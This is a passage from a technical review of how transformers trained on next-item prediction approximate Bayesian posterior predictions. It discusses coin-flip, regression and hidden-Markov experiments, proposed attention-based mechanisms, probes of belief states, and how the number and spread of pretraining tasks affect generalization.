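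The third test measures predictions after a token that has just appeared for the first time, so the context contains no examples of what follows it. In the shared-base source, the rest of the context still shows which tokens are common. At depth 1, after 64 tokens, informed Bayes saved 0.799 bits compared with giving all 64 tokens equal probability, and an eight-layer transformer saved 0.793. A simple heuristic that favours frequent tokens could explain the result at this depth. At depth 8, the loss of a predictor that used only token counts was 0.211 bits higher than that of informed Bayes, while the transformer's was 0.012 bits higher. In the uniform-base source, where the successors of other tokens give no information about what follows the new one, a transformer trained on that source made nearly uniform predictions.

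The last test measures the value of copying, which means raising the probability of whatever followed a token the last time it appeared. Copying helps only if different tokens tend to have different successors. Feder and Urbanke trained matched pairs of four-layer transformers, one on ordinary shared-base sequences and the other on the same sequences with everything after the first token shuffled. The second network could therefore learn token frequencies but not transitions. On ordinary test sequences at depth 3, after 64 tokens, the first network's loss was 0.263 bits lower than the second's, and informed Bayes's loss was 0.262 bits lower than that of a frequency-only Bayesian predictor. The standard errors are nearly 0.03, so such close agreement is partly luck. At depth 0 every token has the same successors, and using order slightly increased the loss for both the transformer and informed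 Bayes.

### What a small gap shows

For both coin priors, the average KL divergence between the transformer's predictions and the exact Bayesian predictions was around 0.00001 bits per flip. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, their probabilities of heads therefore differed by about 0.002 or less on average. The final hidden-encoding gap was larger, at 0.0024 bits, and the same bound allows the probability of an event to differ by up to about 0.03 on average.

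We also need to compare the gap with the difference between rival predictors. After 1,024 tokens of the hidden-encoding source, the regrets of informed Bayes and the Bayesian that ignores the pairs differ by 0.086 bits, so a gap of 0.002 bits is small enough for us to tell which of them the eight-layer network resembles. If they differed by only 0.001 bits, we could infer very little from the same gap about whether the network had found the pairs.

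The average covers only contexts that are likely in pretraining. When Feder and Urbanke tested the coin transformers on coins outside the narrow prior, the transformers no longer closely matched informed Bayes. On a coin with a bias of 0.4, the transformer trained on the narrow prior had a regret of 0.130 bits after 256 flips, compared with 0.151 for informed Bayes with the same prior. The difference was larger when a coin's bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 flips. One hundred flips after the switch, heads typically make up about 46% of the flips so far, and informed Bayes usually still assigns almost all probability to a bias of 0.2. The transformer's regret at that point was 0.174 bits lower than that of informed Bayes, but by the end of the sequence it was 0.03 bits higher.

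This departure helped the narrow-prior transformer for part of the sequence, but it meant the transformer failed to match the Bayesian predictor for its training prior. It had seen almost no sequences with such mixed counts in training. The transformer trained on uniform biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference on all the same tests.

The transformers followed informed Bayes well when the labels were shuffled, likely because the prior for each symbol's transition table covers every possible table. Each symbol on its own still behaves like something from the training data, even though the pair does not. Being outside the training family may therefore matter less than whether the quantities the network extracts from a context fall within their usual range.

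A small gap between a transformer's predictions and exact Bayesian predictions does not show how the transformer computes them. It also does not show how close much larger systems would come, because the tests used synthetic data, sequences of at most 64 tokens and networks of at most 26 million parameters.

### Mixtures of regression families

Earlier evidence comes from regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer transformer on functions with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was either 3 or −3, with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian distribution. This gives two families of functions, and the context doesn't state which one applies. Since the training loss was squared error, the exact reference is the posterior mean, which combines the two families' own posterior means, m₁ and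 m₂:

posterior mean = β₁m₁ + β₂m₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the families. Suppose the first example has a first input of 1, nine other inputs whose squares add up to 9, and an output of 3. If the first coefficient is 3, the other nine terms must add up to 0. If it is −3, they must add up to 6, which is two standard deviations from the mean of their sum. The odds are therefore e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of 3. The posterior mean of the first coefficient is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × (−3) = 2.28, a value the coefficient can never have.

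The transformer's errors were almost identical to those of the exact posterior mean at every context length. To recover the coefficients implied by the network's predictions, Panwar and colleagues also kept the context fixed, collected predictions for 20 new inputs and solved the resulting equations. These coefficients almost exactly matched the Bayesian ones. Comparing coefficients is a stricter test than comparing errors, because two predictors can be wrong by the same amount in different directions.

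They argue that the result challenges the idea that a model first recognizes the type of task and then solves it, because the Bayesian formula does both together. The outputs rule out an early, all-or-nothing choice of family, but they are consistent with a network that calculates m₁ and m₂ in separate steps and then averages them.

Panwar and colleagues extended the comparison to many other function families, including sparse regression, neural networks and decision trees, although the reference was not always exact. When no formula existed, they sampled numerically from the posterior, and when that failed too, they used a strong conventional method. Agreement with a conventional method is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how far that method is from the Bayesian answer. They also found that permuting the examples in ordinary linear regression did not affect the transformer's performance.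 This is not quite a full test of order invariance, because average performance can stay the same while individual predictions change.

One of their experiments shows how a prior can look like a built-in preference. They trained transformers on functions made from waves of ten frequencies. When every function could contain all ten, the networks showed no preference among frequencies after two examples. They also trained networks on a mixture of ten families of functions. The first family had only the lowest frequency, the second had the lowest two, and so on. With few examples, these networks favoured low frequencies, as a Bayesian predictor would, because the lowest frequency occurs in all ten families and the highest in only one. Pretraining on a mixture weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference.

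Panwar and colleagues conclude that transformers add no bias of their own in this setting. This is too strong as a general claim, because some of their other networks succeeded on function families missing from pretraining, which a Bayesian predictor with the training prior would not do.

### Sampling a whole posterior

Statisticians often need the shape of a posterior as well as its mean, for example to see whether a parameter has two separate plausible values. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers to produce samples from the posterior. For each training example, a program draws hidden parameters from the prior, then a dataset that depends on them. A transformer encoder processes the dataset, and a second network, the decoder, learns to turn random noise into parameter values.

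The decoder learns by flow matching. It receives the encoder's summary of the dataset and a point on the straight line between a random noise vector and the true parameters, and it learns to output the direction from the noise to the parameters. Different parameters could have produced the same dataset, so the best output is an average of the possible directions. After training, a numerical solver starts from new noise and follows the decoder's directions in small steps. The end point is approximately a sample from the posterior, and each run from new noise gives another sample.

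Reuter and colleagues compared these samples with the exact posterior when a formula existed, and otherwise with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that they treat as the gold standard. They ran the same comparison for five faster methods. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the most probable parameters. The other four, all variational methods, search a chosen family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

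The main score measures how well a classifier can distinguish a method's samples from the reference samples, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A second score, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far one set of samples would have to move to match the other. Lower is better for both. The tests used 50 synthetic and 17 real datasets, with three kinds of model: generalized linear models, such as ordinary regression; factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors; and Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as overlapping clusters.

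| Model and data | Classifier score, transformer | Classifier score, best variational method | Distance, transformer | Distance, best variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear, synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.556 | 1.580 |
| Generalized linear, real | 0.648 | 0.664 | 0.387 | 0.370 |
| Factor analysis, synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.409 | 1.955 |
| Factor analysis, real | 0.751 | 0.902 | 0.583 | 0.251 |
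| Gaussian mixture, synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 | 4.348 | 7.489 |
| Gaussian mixture, real | 0.881 | 0.957 | 10.691 | 11.521 |

The Laplace approximation had a classifier score of 1.000 in every row. The transformer did clearly better than all five methods on synthetic data, which came from its training distribution. On real data, its lead in generalized linear models nearly disappeared. In factor analysis, the two scores disagreed, and Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in the distance calculation. Even the good results are some way from exact, since a score of 0.825 means the classifier can usually tell the transformer's samples from the reference. In generalized linear models with 20 or 50 parameters, the transformer was no better than the other methods. Its accuracy also fell as the test data moved further from the training distribution.

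Unlike next-item predictors, these networks received the true hidden parameters of every dataset during training, and each network handled only one of the 17 model variants. The experiment shows that a transformer can map a dataset to a fair approximation of its posterior, but it doesn't show that next-item training would lead it to do so.

### Recovering a network's implied beliefs

Aswadi and colleagues used predictive Monte Carlo to recover a coin-trained transformer's implied prior and posterior from flips it generated. The method applies to networks trained only to predict the next item. It relies on de Finetti's theorem, under which any infinite exchangeable sequence of flips is equivalent to drawing a bias at random and then flipping a coin with that bias. The bias is the long-run share of heads, so if the network's generated sequences are exchangeable, each long sequence gives one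 draw of the bias.

The method works for other tasks if a long enough sequence reveals the hidden quantity. For regression, a program draws new random inputs, the network generates an output for each one, and ordinary least squares on the completed sequence gives one draw of the coefficients. For Markov chains, each run gives a table of transition frequencies. Because runs are finite, each draw has a small added error. For example, the share of heads in 1,000 flips of a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 0.016. The method can be slow because every generated item requires a pass through the network and every run yields a single draw.

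Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on networks trained with a small, fixed set of tasks. One regression network was pretrained on only eight coefficient vectors, all drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Its implied prior was concentrated near those eight vectors rather than spread out like the Gaussian. After prompts from the training tasks, its implied posterior closely matched the exact posterior based on the eight vectors. They found the same pattern when the task was an unknown distribution over twelve tokens, and a somewhat looser match for Markov chains.

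The regression network was harder to interpret after a prompt from a new task. Its implied posterior matched neither the exact posterior for the eight training vectors nor the one for the full Gaussian. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations without choosing between them. The network may have a posterior that differs from both, or its generated sequences may not be even approximately exchangeable, in which case the method's output isn't a posterior.

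The rule h²/(h² + t²) illustrates the second possibility. If it starts from two heads and a tail and generates its own flips, whichever side is ahead tends to increase its share, so long runs end up almost entirely heads or almost entirely tails. The histogram would pile up at 0 and 1 and seem to show a belief in coins that always land on the same side. Yet no such coin could have produced the prompt, which contains both heads and tails.

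The martingale property is one way to guard against this. It is weaker than exchangeability, but it still makes the predictions converge along each generated run, so the method has a well-defined limit. Aswadi and colleagues review checks on trained networks, which have had mixed results. Nagler and Rügamer found that the property fails for TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables of data. Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN also violates a relaxed version, although uncertainty intervals from its generated data still contained the true value about as often as they should. Fortini and colleagues tested a still weaker condition, with a positive result for a small transformer trained on coin flips and inconclusive results for TabPFN.

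Aswadi and colleagues did not run these checks on their own networks. On familiar prompts, agreement with a known posterior is itself good evidence that the method worked. On the unfamiliar regression prompts, there is no such agreement, and testing the conditions directly would take more computation than anyone currently has.

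## How can one pass through the network compute a posterior prediction?

A transformer makes each prediction by applying a fixed number of layers in order, so it can't loop through the possible tasks one at a time. In Feder and Urbanke's tests, a transformer could still come within a few thousandths of a bit of the exact Bayesian answer. One explanation is that the network adds up the relevant information from earlier items into a sufficient statistic, without considering each task separately, then converts this summary into a prediction using a rule determined by the prior.

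At each position in the sequence, the network holds a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each position, all lists of numbers. It scores how well a position's query matches the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. The second part, the feed-forward layer, applies the same non-linear function at every position, using only the numbers already there, including what attention has added.

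### Counting flips and adding up examples

For coin flips, suppose an attention head gives every flip the same score, with a value of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its output is the share of heads, which leaves out how many flips there were. A marker at the start of the sequence can fix this. If the marker has a value of 0.5 and gets twice the weight of a flip, the output after h heads and t tails is

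(2 × 0.5 + h) / (2 + h + t) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

This is the exact prediction under the uniform prior. The marker brings the prior into the calculation by acting like two imaginary flips, one head and one tail.

The narrow prior, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, needs the same counts but a different conversion. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the probability of another head is

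0.2 + 0.6 × 4^d / (1 + 4^d)

which gives 0.68 when d is 1. Feed-forward layers can approximate this S-shaped curve. Two networks trained on the two priors could therefore count flips in the same way and differ only in what they do with the counts. These are hand-made examples, so they show that the calculation fits inside a transformer but not that a trained one does it this way.

In linear regression, the summary consists of sums over the examples. Let X be a table with one input per row, and y the list of outputs. The matrix X′X contains the sum of the products of each pair of input coordinates, and the vector X′y contains the sum of each coordinate times the output. Attention can collect both once an earlier layer has combined each input with its output. If the prior and the noise are Gaussian with known variances, these sums determine the whole posterior. Its mean is the ridge regression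 solution with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Computing this mean involves solving a set of linear equations, which is harder than dividing one count by another.

### Layers as steps of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how layers could solve these equations gradually. They removed the softmax, which leaves linear attention, a plain weighted sum. Suppose all the regression coefficients start at zero and we take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over N examples. With step size η, the prediction for a new input x becomes

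(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ · x is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Linear attention computes this directly, with x as the query, the xᵢ as keys and the yᵢ as values. The same layer can also subtract the current prediction from every yᵢ, so that the next layer works on the remaining errors. A stack of layers then carries out a series of steps without ever storing the coefficients.

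In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) showed ways to build regression updates from ordinary transformer layers. In one construction, a fixed number of layers performs a gradient step on a single example. In another, the layers update the exact ridge solution to include a single example, using a formula that avoids inverting the matrix from scratch. This update needs working space that grows with the square of the number of input coordinates.

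An iterative algorithm and a Bayesian calculation can give the same answer, as a case with one coefficient shows. Take the examples (3, 2) and (4, 1), whose sums are 25 for the squared inputs and 10 for the inputs times the outputs. If the noise and prior variances are equal, the penalty is 1, and each gradient step changes the coefficient w as follows:

w ← w + η(10 − 26w)

The value of w stops changing only at 10/26, or about 0.385, which is the posterior mean. With a step size of 0.03, w goes from 0 to 0.300, then 0.366, then 0.381, and each step removes 78% of the remaining error. Gradient descent therefore converges to the answer that Bayes' rule gives. A network with too few layers stops before it reaches the posterior mean. A different prior variance would change the penalty and therefore the value that w converges to.

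The best evidence that training finds such weights comes from the simplest networks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on newly drawn regression tasks, each with ten input coordinates and ten examples. The trained layer's loss was identical to the loss after one step of gradient descent. Weights halfway between the trained and hand-built weights also had the same loss, which suggests that training had found essentially the same solution.

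*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) explain why. For a single linear layer, the weights with the lowest loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Other work has analysed training itself in a simplified architecture. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reviews these results but questions whether such basic attention is suited to in-context learning in general.

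The evidence for deeper, standard transformers is less direct. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on regression with eight coordinates and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods. On noise-free data, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which is the Bayesian answer as noise approaches zero. At every noise level tested, ridge regression fitted a large network's predictions best when it used the Bayesian penalty. Networks could make ridge-like predictions with less working space than the exact construction needs, so they had probably found a more efficient method.

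Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small models for recovering a chosen quantity from a network's activations. In a problem with four coordinates, X′y became recoverable around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. This is the order we would expect if the network first collects sums and then solves for the coefficients. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones, which doesn't fit the hand-built versions. A probe can also recover information that the network never uses, so these results are only suggestive.

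### From a best guess to a whole distribution

These constructions produce a best guess but no measure of uncertainty. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend them to Gaussian process regression, where the posterior predictive is a Gaussian. Its variance doesn't depend on the observed outputs, and the same kind of iteration can find it. In the one-coefficient example, we replace 10 with the new input x, and the iteration converges to x/26. Multiplying this by x and by the noise variance gives the part of the predictive variance that comes from not knowing the coefficient.

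Kang and colleagues give explicit weights for attention layers that run both iterations side by side. A feed-forward network then turns the mean and variance into probabilities for C equal intervals of the output. Their theorem limits the total variation distance from the exact distribution, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

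e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

where L is the number of attention layers and ρ, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the iteration converges faster. The error of the feed-forward conversion is δ, and ε is the probability of an output outside the range that the intervals cover. Extra layers therefore shrink the first term exponentially but do nothing for the others.

The theorem assumes that the prior's covariance function and the noise variance are fixed and known. Attention must also compute its weights with this covariance function instead of the usual softmax. The step size must be small enough for the iteration to converge, and this limit depends on the data. In the one-coefficient example, a step of 0.03 works when the squared inputs add up to 25. If more examples raise this sum to 100, each step roughly doubles the error and the iteration diverges.

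Kang and colleagues prove that, for two common covariance functions, the largest safe step shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Normalizing the attention weights so that they sum to one, as softmax does, removes this problem. The team trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalized weights but stayed stable with them. This supports the theory's account of why normalization matters, but the trained networks kept much of the hand-designed structure. Kang and colleagues also state that their theorem doesn't show that standard pretraining finds this mechanism.

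### Comparing architectures

Another approach is to train different architectures on tasks that require different summaries, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* does with networks of a few million parameters or fewer. In its mapping task, each sequence has its own random one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After nine pairs, a new input is equally likely to go to any of the 11 unused outputs, so a record of the outputs seen so far is enough to predict its output. In the hidden-state task, each sequence comes from its own five-state hidden Markov model. The sequence begins with the model's probabilities, and the network must keep updating its estimate of the state. The recall task presents 16 pairs of cues and targets, then repeats some cues and asks for their targets.

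| Network | Mapping, entropy error (bits) | Hidden state, entropy error (bits) | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Entropy error is the average difference in uncertainty between the network's prediction and the exact one. Mamba is a newer sequential design that controls its memory according to the input. The plain feed-forward network received the whole context at once but had no attention. In a regression task with three coefficients, the transformer's average KL divergence from the exact prediction was 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits), compared with 0.22 nats for the feed-forward network.

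An LSTM can thus accumulate a fixed kind of summary, but in these tests it failed when the summary had to evolve or the network had to look up an item by its content. The paper limits this conclusion to its own training procedure. Precision also varied a lot between set-ups. A transformer tuned for the hidden-state task had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the similarly sized transformer in the table. On sequences 2.5 times longer than those in training, its error rose to 0.029 bits.

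In the mapping transformer, attention focused more narrowly with depth on the outputs that the context had not ruled out. Linear probes for the entropy of the exact prediction improved most across the feed-forward layers. The paper concludes that attention mainly finds the relevant information and feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. This fits the account of collecting and then converting. But entropy is a single number that can be computed from the network's output, so recovering it is weak evidence that the network stores a posterior.

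The researchers also tested networks with parts missing. Removing any single layer of the mapping transformer increased its error more than tenfold. For the hidden-state task, they trained a version without attention in the top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps, but at 30 steps it was 0.56 bits, compared with 0.0125 for the full network. Attention in the top layers therefore matters for accuracy on sequences longer than those used in training. These tests show which parts a prediction depends on, but not what those parts represent.

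### Belief states in the residual stream

When a hidden state changes over time, a predictor needs more than counts to track it. It needs the belief state, which is the posterior over the current hidden state. After each token, Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the probabilities of moving to each state and emitting that token, then rescales the result. This calculation proceeds one token at a time, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, argue that attention heads carry out a parallel, partial version of it. They predicted the attention patterns and the arrangement of the activations in detail by adapting the equations for optimal prediction to the limits of attention.

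The main evidence that transformers represent belief states comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, appeared in data not used to fit the map, and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

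In Mess3, though, the belief can be calculated linearly from the next-token probabilities, so the fractal could just reflect the network's output. Shai and colleagues also tested a process without this problem, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's activations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the activations of all the layers were combined. Keeping these distinctions helps the network because they affect later predictions, which also count toward the training loss. Shai and colleagues had not yet tested whether the network uses these representations to update its predictions.

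Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a causal test on the same Mess3 network. They changed its activations along the directions a probe had found and checked whether the output changed to match the new belief.

| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
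| Directions trained on the effect of edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary probe decoded the belief best, but editing along its directions barely affected the output because the probe weights each direction by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight. Ridge regression limits this effect by adding a constant, the penalty, to the denominator. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by how well edits work.

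The successful edits show that the network's output depends on these directions, but not that the network updates a posterior, because the edits took place at the final normalization step, just before the network converts activations into token probabilities. In Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so changing the beliefs at that step is much like changing the probabilities.

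A harder test would alter information that has no effect on the current output, then check whether later outputs change correctly. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses such a task, where each state has a visible part and a hidden bit. An edit changes only the hidden bit, and the task's rule determines what should happen after the next move. The paper warns that an edit can have the right effect without recreating an activation that the network normally uses. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also requires any proposed internal states to predict transitions in new data, and compares trained networks with an untrained one.

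*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports causal evidence from a transformer trained on sequences produced by interacting agents. Replacing the part of the residual stream that encodes the belief about one agent moved the network's predictions close to the Bayesian prediction for the new belief. Partial replacements also worked, which suggests that the network learned a general function from beliefs to predictions.

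Similar representations appear in language models that were not trained on these processes. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, most of them invented for the study. The models had to infer both the process and its current state. Ordinary least-squares linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. This type of probe failed in Emneby and colleagues' test, but replacing the encoded belief with an unrelated one made the models' predictions much worse, which would not happen if the models did not use the directions encoding it.

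Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models could predict well, but the predictions were still not exact. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a linear readout from the activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output. The models therefore held information about the hidden state that their predictions only partly reflected.

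## How do the number and spread of pretraining tasks change what a model can infer?

If a network's prior comes from its pretraining tasks, a network that saw only a few tasks should be unable to infer any others. Pretraining contains a finite number of tasks, but users bring tasks that were not in the training data. Two Bayesian predictors represent the extremes of how a network could behave. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the tasks seen in pretraining, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn. Comparing a trained network's predictions with those of both predictors shows which one it resembles.

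### One list of tasks, two predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison experimentally in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector w of eight regression coefficients. Before training, the researchers drew M such vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, picked at random, to generate 16 examples. An example pairs an input x of eight random numbers with an output, w · x plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. The transformer predicted each output from its input and the examples before it. The researchers drew new inputs and noise for every example, so only the tasks repeated.

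The training loss was squared error, so the best prediction for a new input multiplies it by the posterior mean of w. For the memorizing predictor, this mean is an average of the M pretraining vectors, weighted by how well each one fits the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ Lᵢ, with Lᵢ = exp[−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²]

Here Lᵢ is the likelihood of vector i, up to a constant, j runs over the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The prior probabilities cancel because all M vectors are equally likely. For the generalizing predictor, the prior is the full Gaussian distribution, and the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution:

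ŵ = (X′X + σ²I)⁻¹ X′y

The penalty equals the noise variance because each coefficient has a prior variance of 1.

The memorizing predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even with one coefficient. Suppose pretraining contained only the slopes +1 and −1, but the true slope is 0.5. The context has two examples, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), which happen to contain no noise. The squared errors total 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for a slope of +1 and 2.25 + 9 = 11.25 for a slope of −1. Dividing the difference of 10 by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 20, so the odds in favour of +1 are e²⁰ to 1, or about 500 million to 1. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates a slope of 1.00. Ridge regression estimates 2.5/5.25 = 0.476, which is the sum of input times output divided by the sum of squared inputs plus the penalty.

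If the same two examples each appeared ten times, ridge regression would estimate 0.498, while the memorizing predictor would still estimate 1.00, but with far greater confidence.

### Where the behaviour changes

The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences, 256 at each of 500,000 steps. With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, its errors closely matched those of the memorizing predictor, and it did very well on the pretraining tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions shifted from the memorizing predictor's towards those of ridge regression. With a little over 30,000 tasks, it predicted about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor, given the same list of pretraining tasks, was still much worse.

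This change was gradual when the amount of training stayed the same. To find a dividing line, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of sequences at each step to 512 and then 1,024, without adding any tasks. Up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training made the network more specialized to its list of tasks and moved its predictions away from ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it moved them closer to ridge regression on both old and new tasks, even though the list was still fixed. The task-diversity threshold, here a number of distinct tasks, lies between these values.

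Even near the threshold, the network trained on about 7,800 sequences per task, since 16,384 tasks shared 128 million sequences. Doubling the number of training steps gave the same crossing point as doubling the number of sequences per step. When the researchers varied both but kept the total number of sequences fixed, the results barely changed.

Raventós and colleagues infer from these trends that the change would become a sharp transition if every task had unlimited sequences. They are extrapolating from finite runs, which also leave open whether the broader behaviour lasts under much longer training. The evidence is firmer that, below the threshold, more data about the same tasks makes a network worse at new ones.

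When a transformer has too many pretraining tasks to store exactly, it may remember them imprecisely, but this doesn't fully explain its performance. The researchers compared it with a memorizing predictor whose prior was blurred by placing a small Gaussian cloud around each pretraining vector. They chose the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better at intermediate numbers of pretraining tasks.

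They also tested tasks partway between two pretraining tasks, keeping the length of each task vector close to that of its neighbours. At the midpoint, a network pretrained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorizing predictor. A network pretrained on 1,024 tasks did better, but not as well as ridge regression, and one pretrained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge regression.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem:

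| Network | Coefficients per task | Threshold (number of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8 | about 2^11.5 (2,900) |
| 8 layers | 8 | between 2^14 and 2^15 |
| 12 layers | 8 | roughly 2^14 |
| 12 layers | 16 | roughly 2^15 |
| 12 layers | 32 | roughly 2^16 |

Making the layers wider or adding more of them raised the threshold in the four-layer network, but extra width had no effect in the eight-layer network. Raventós and colleagues suggest that size affects the threshold only in small networks. The increase fits the idea that a larger network can memorize more tasks, so it takes more of them before the network stops relying on memorization. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse, so a lower threshold is not in itself an improvement.

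Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold for the 12-layer network. The memorizing predictor needs far more tasks than this. A useful pretraining vector has to point in nearly the same direction as the new one, and such vectors become very rare as dimensions are added. The table below gives the share of all directions within 30 degrees of a new task, and how many of 2²⁰ (about a million) random pretraining tasks should fall there.

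| Coefficients | Share of directions within 30 degrees | Expected number among 2²⁰ tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 790 | 1,300 |
| 16 | 1 in 285,000 | 4 |
| 32 | 1 in 26 billion | 0.00004 |

The experimental results are consistent with this account. With 2²⁰ pretraining tasks, the transformer's predictions on new tasks stayed close to those of ridge regression at every dimension tested, while those of the memorizing predictor moved further away as the dimension grew.

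### Why "non-Bayesian"?

Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the network's predictions differ from those of the memorizing predictor, which is the Bayesian predictor for the actual pretraining distribution. A network trained on more tasks than the threshold has a higher pretraining loss than the memorizing predictor, and training it on more data moves it closer to ridge regression, not to the memorizing predictor. The argument from next-item loss therefore predicts the wrong behaviour here, and something other than the loss has to explain why the network learns ridge regression.

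The label can mislead, since the network's outputs above the threshold still match a Bayesian posterior mean, but with a prior that differs from the pretraining task distribution. The researchers also drew the pretraining vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Above the threshold, the network then came close to the best predictor for the Laplace distribution. So the network learns the shape of the distribution the list was sampled from, rather than using ridge regression as a fixed default.

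The success of Panwar and colleagues' networks on function families missing from pretraining likewise came when pretraining included enough different tasks.

### Many tasks can still be a narrow prior

In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the pretraining vectors always came from the whole Gaussian distribution, so adding more vectors also covered the space more evenly. In practice, however, a training set might contain millions of tasks that are all alike.

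Suppose pretraining in the one-coefficient example instead used a million different slopes, evenly spaced between 0.9 and 1.1. After the same two examples, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), the Bayesian predictor for these slopes estimates a slope of 0.97, almost the same wrong answer as with only the slopes +1 and −1. Its estimate can never go below 0.9, however many examples follow. Adding more slopes between 0.9 and 1.1 would not help, because the examples fit a slope of 0.5, which is outside that range.

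Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured the effect of spread separately from number. Each task was a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, so it was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Pretraining tasks came from a cap around one pole of the sphere, and a larger half-angle meant a wider spread of tasks. A half-angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it. They trained twelve networks, with half-angles from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, on contexts of up to 50 noiseless examples. They then tested each network on narrow bands of tasks at different distances from the pole.

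Every training sequence used a new task, so each network trained on about 7.4 million tasks over 58,000 steps of 128 sequences. The narrowest cap covered less than a millionth of the sphere's surface. The network trained only on tasks from that cap could learn new tasks inside it but failed on tasks outside it.

The network did better on tasks outside the cap as the cap widened. It had some success there once the cap's half-angle reached 45 degrees. At about 120 degrees, it did almost equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite the pole. This transition point is approximate because the half-angles rose in steps of 15 degrees. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

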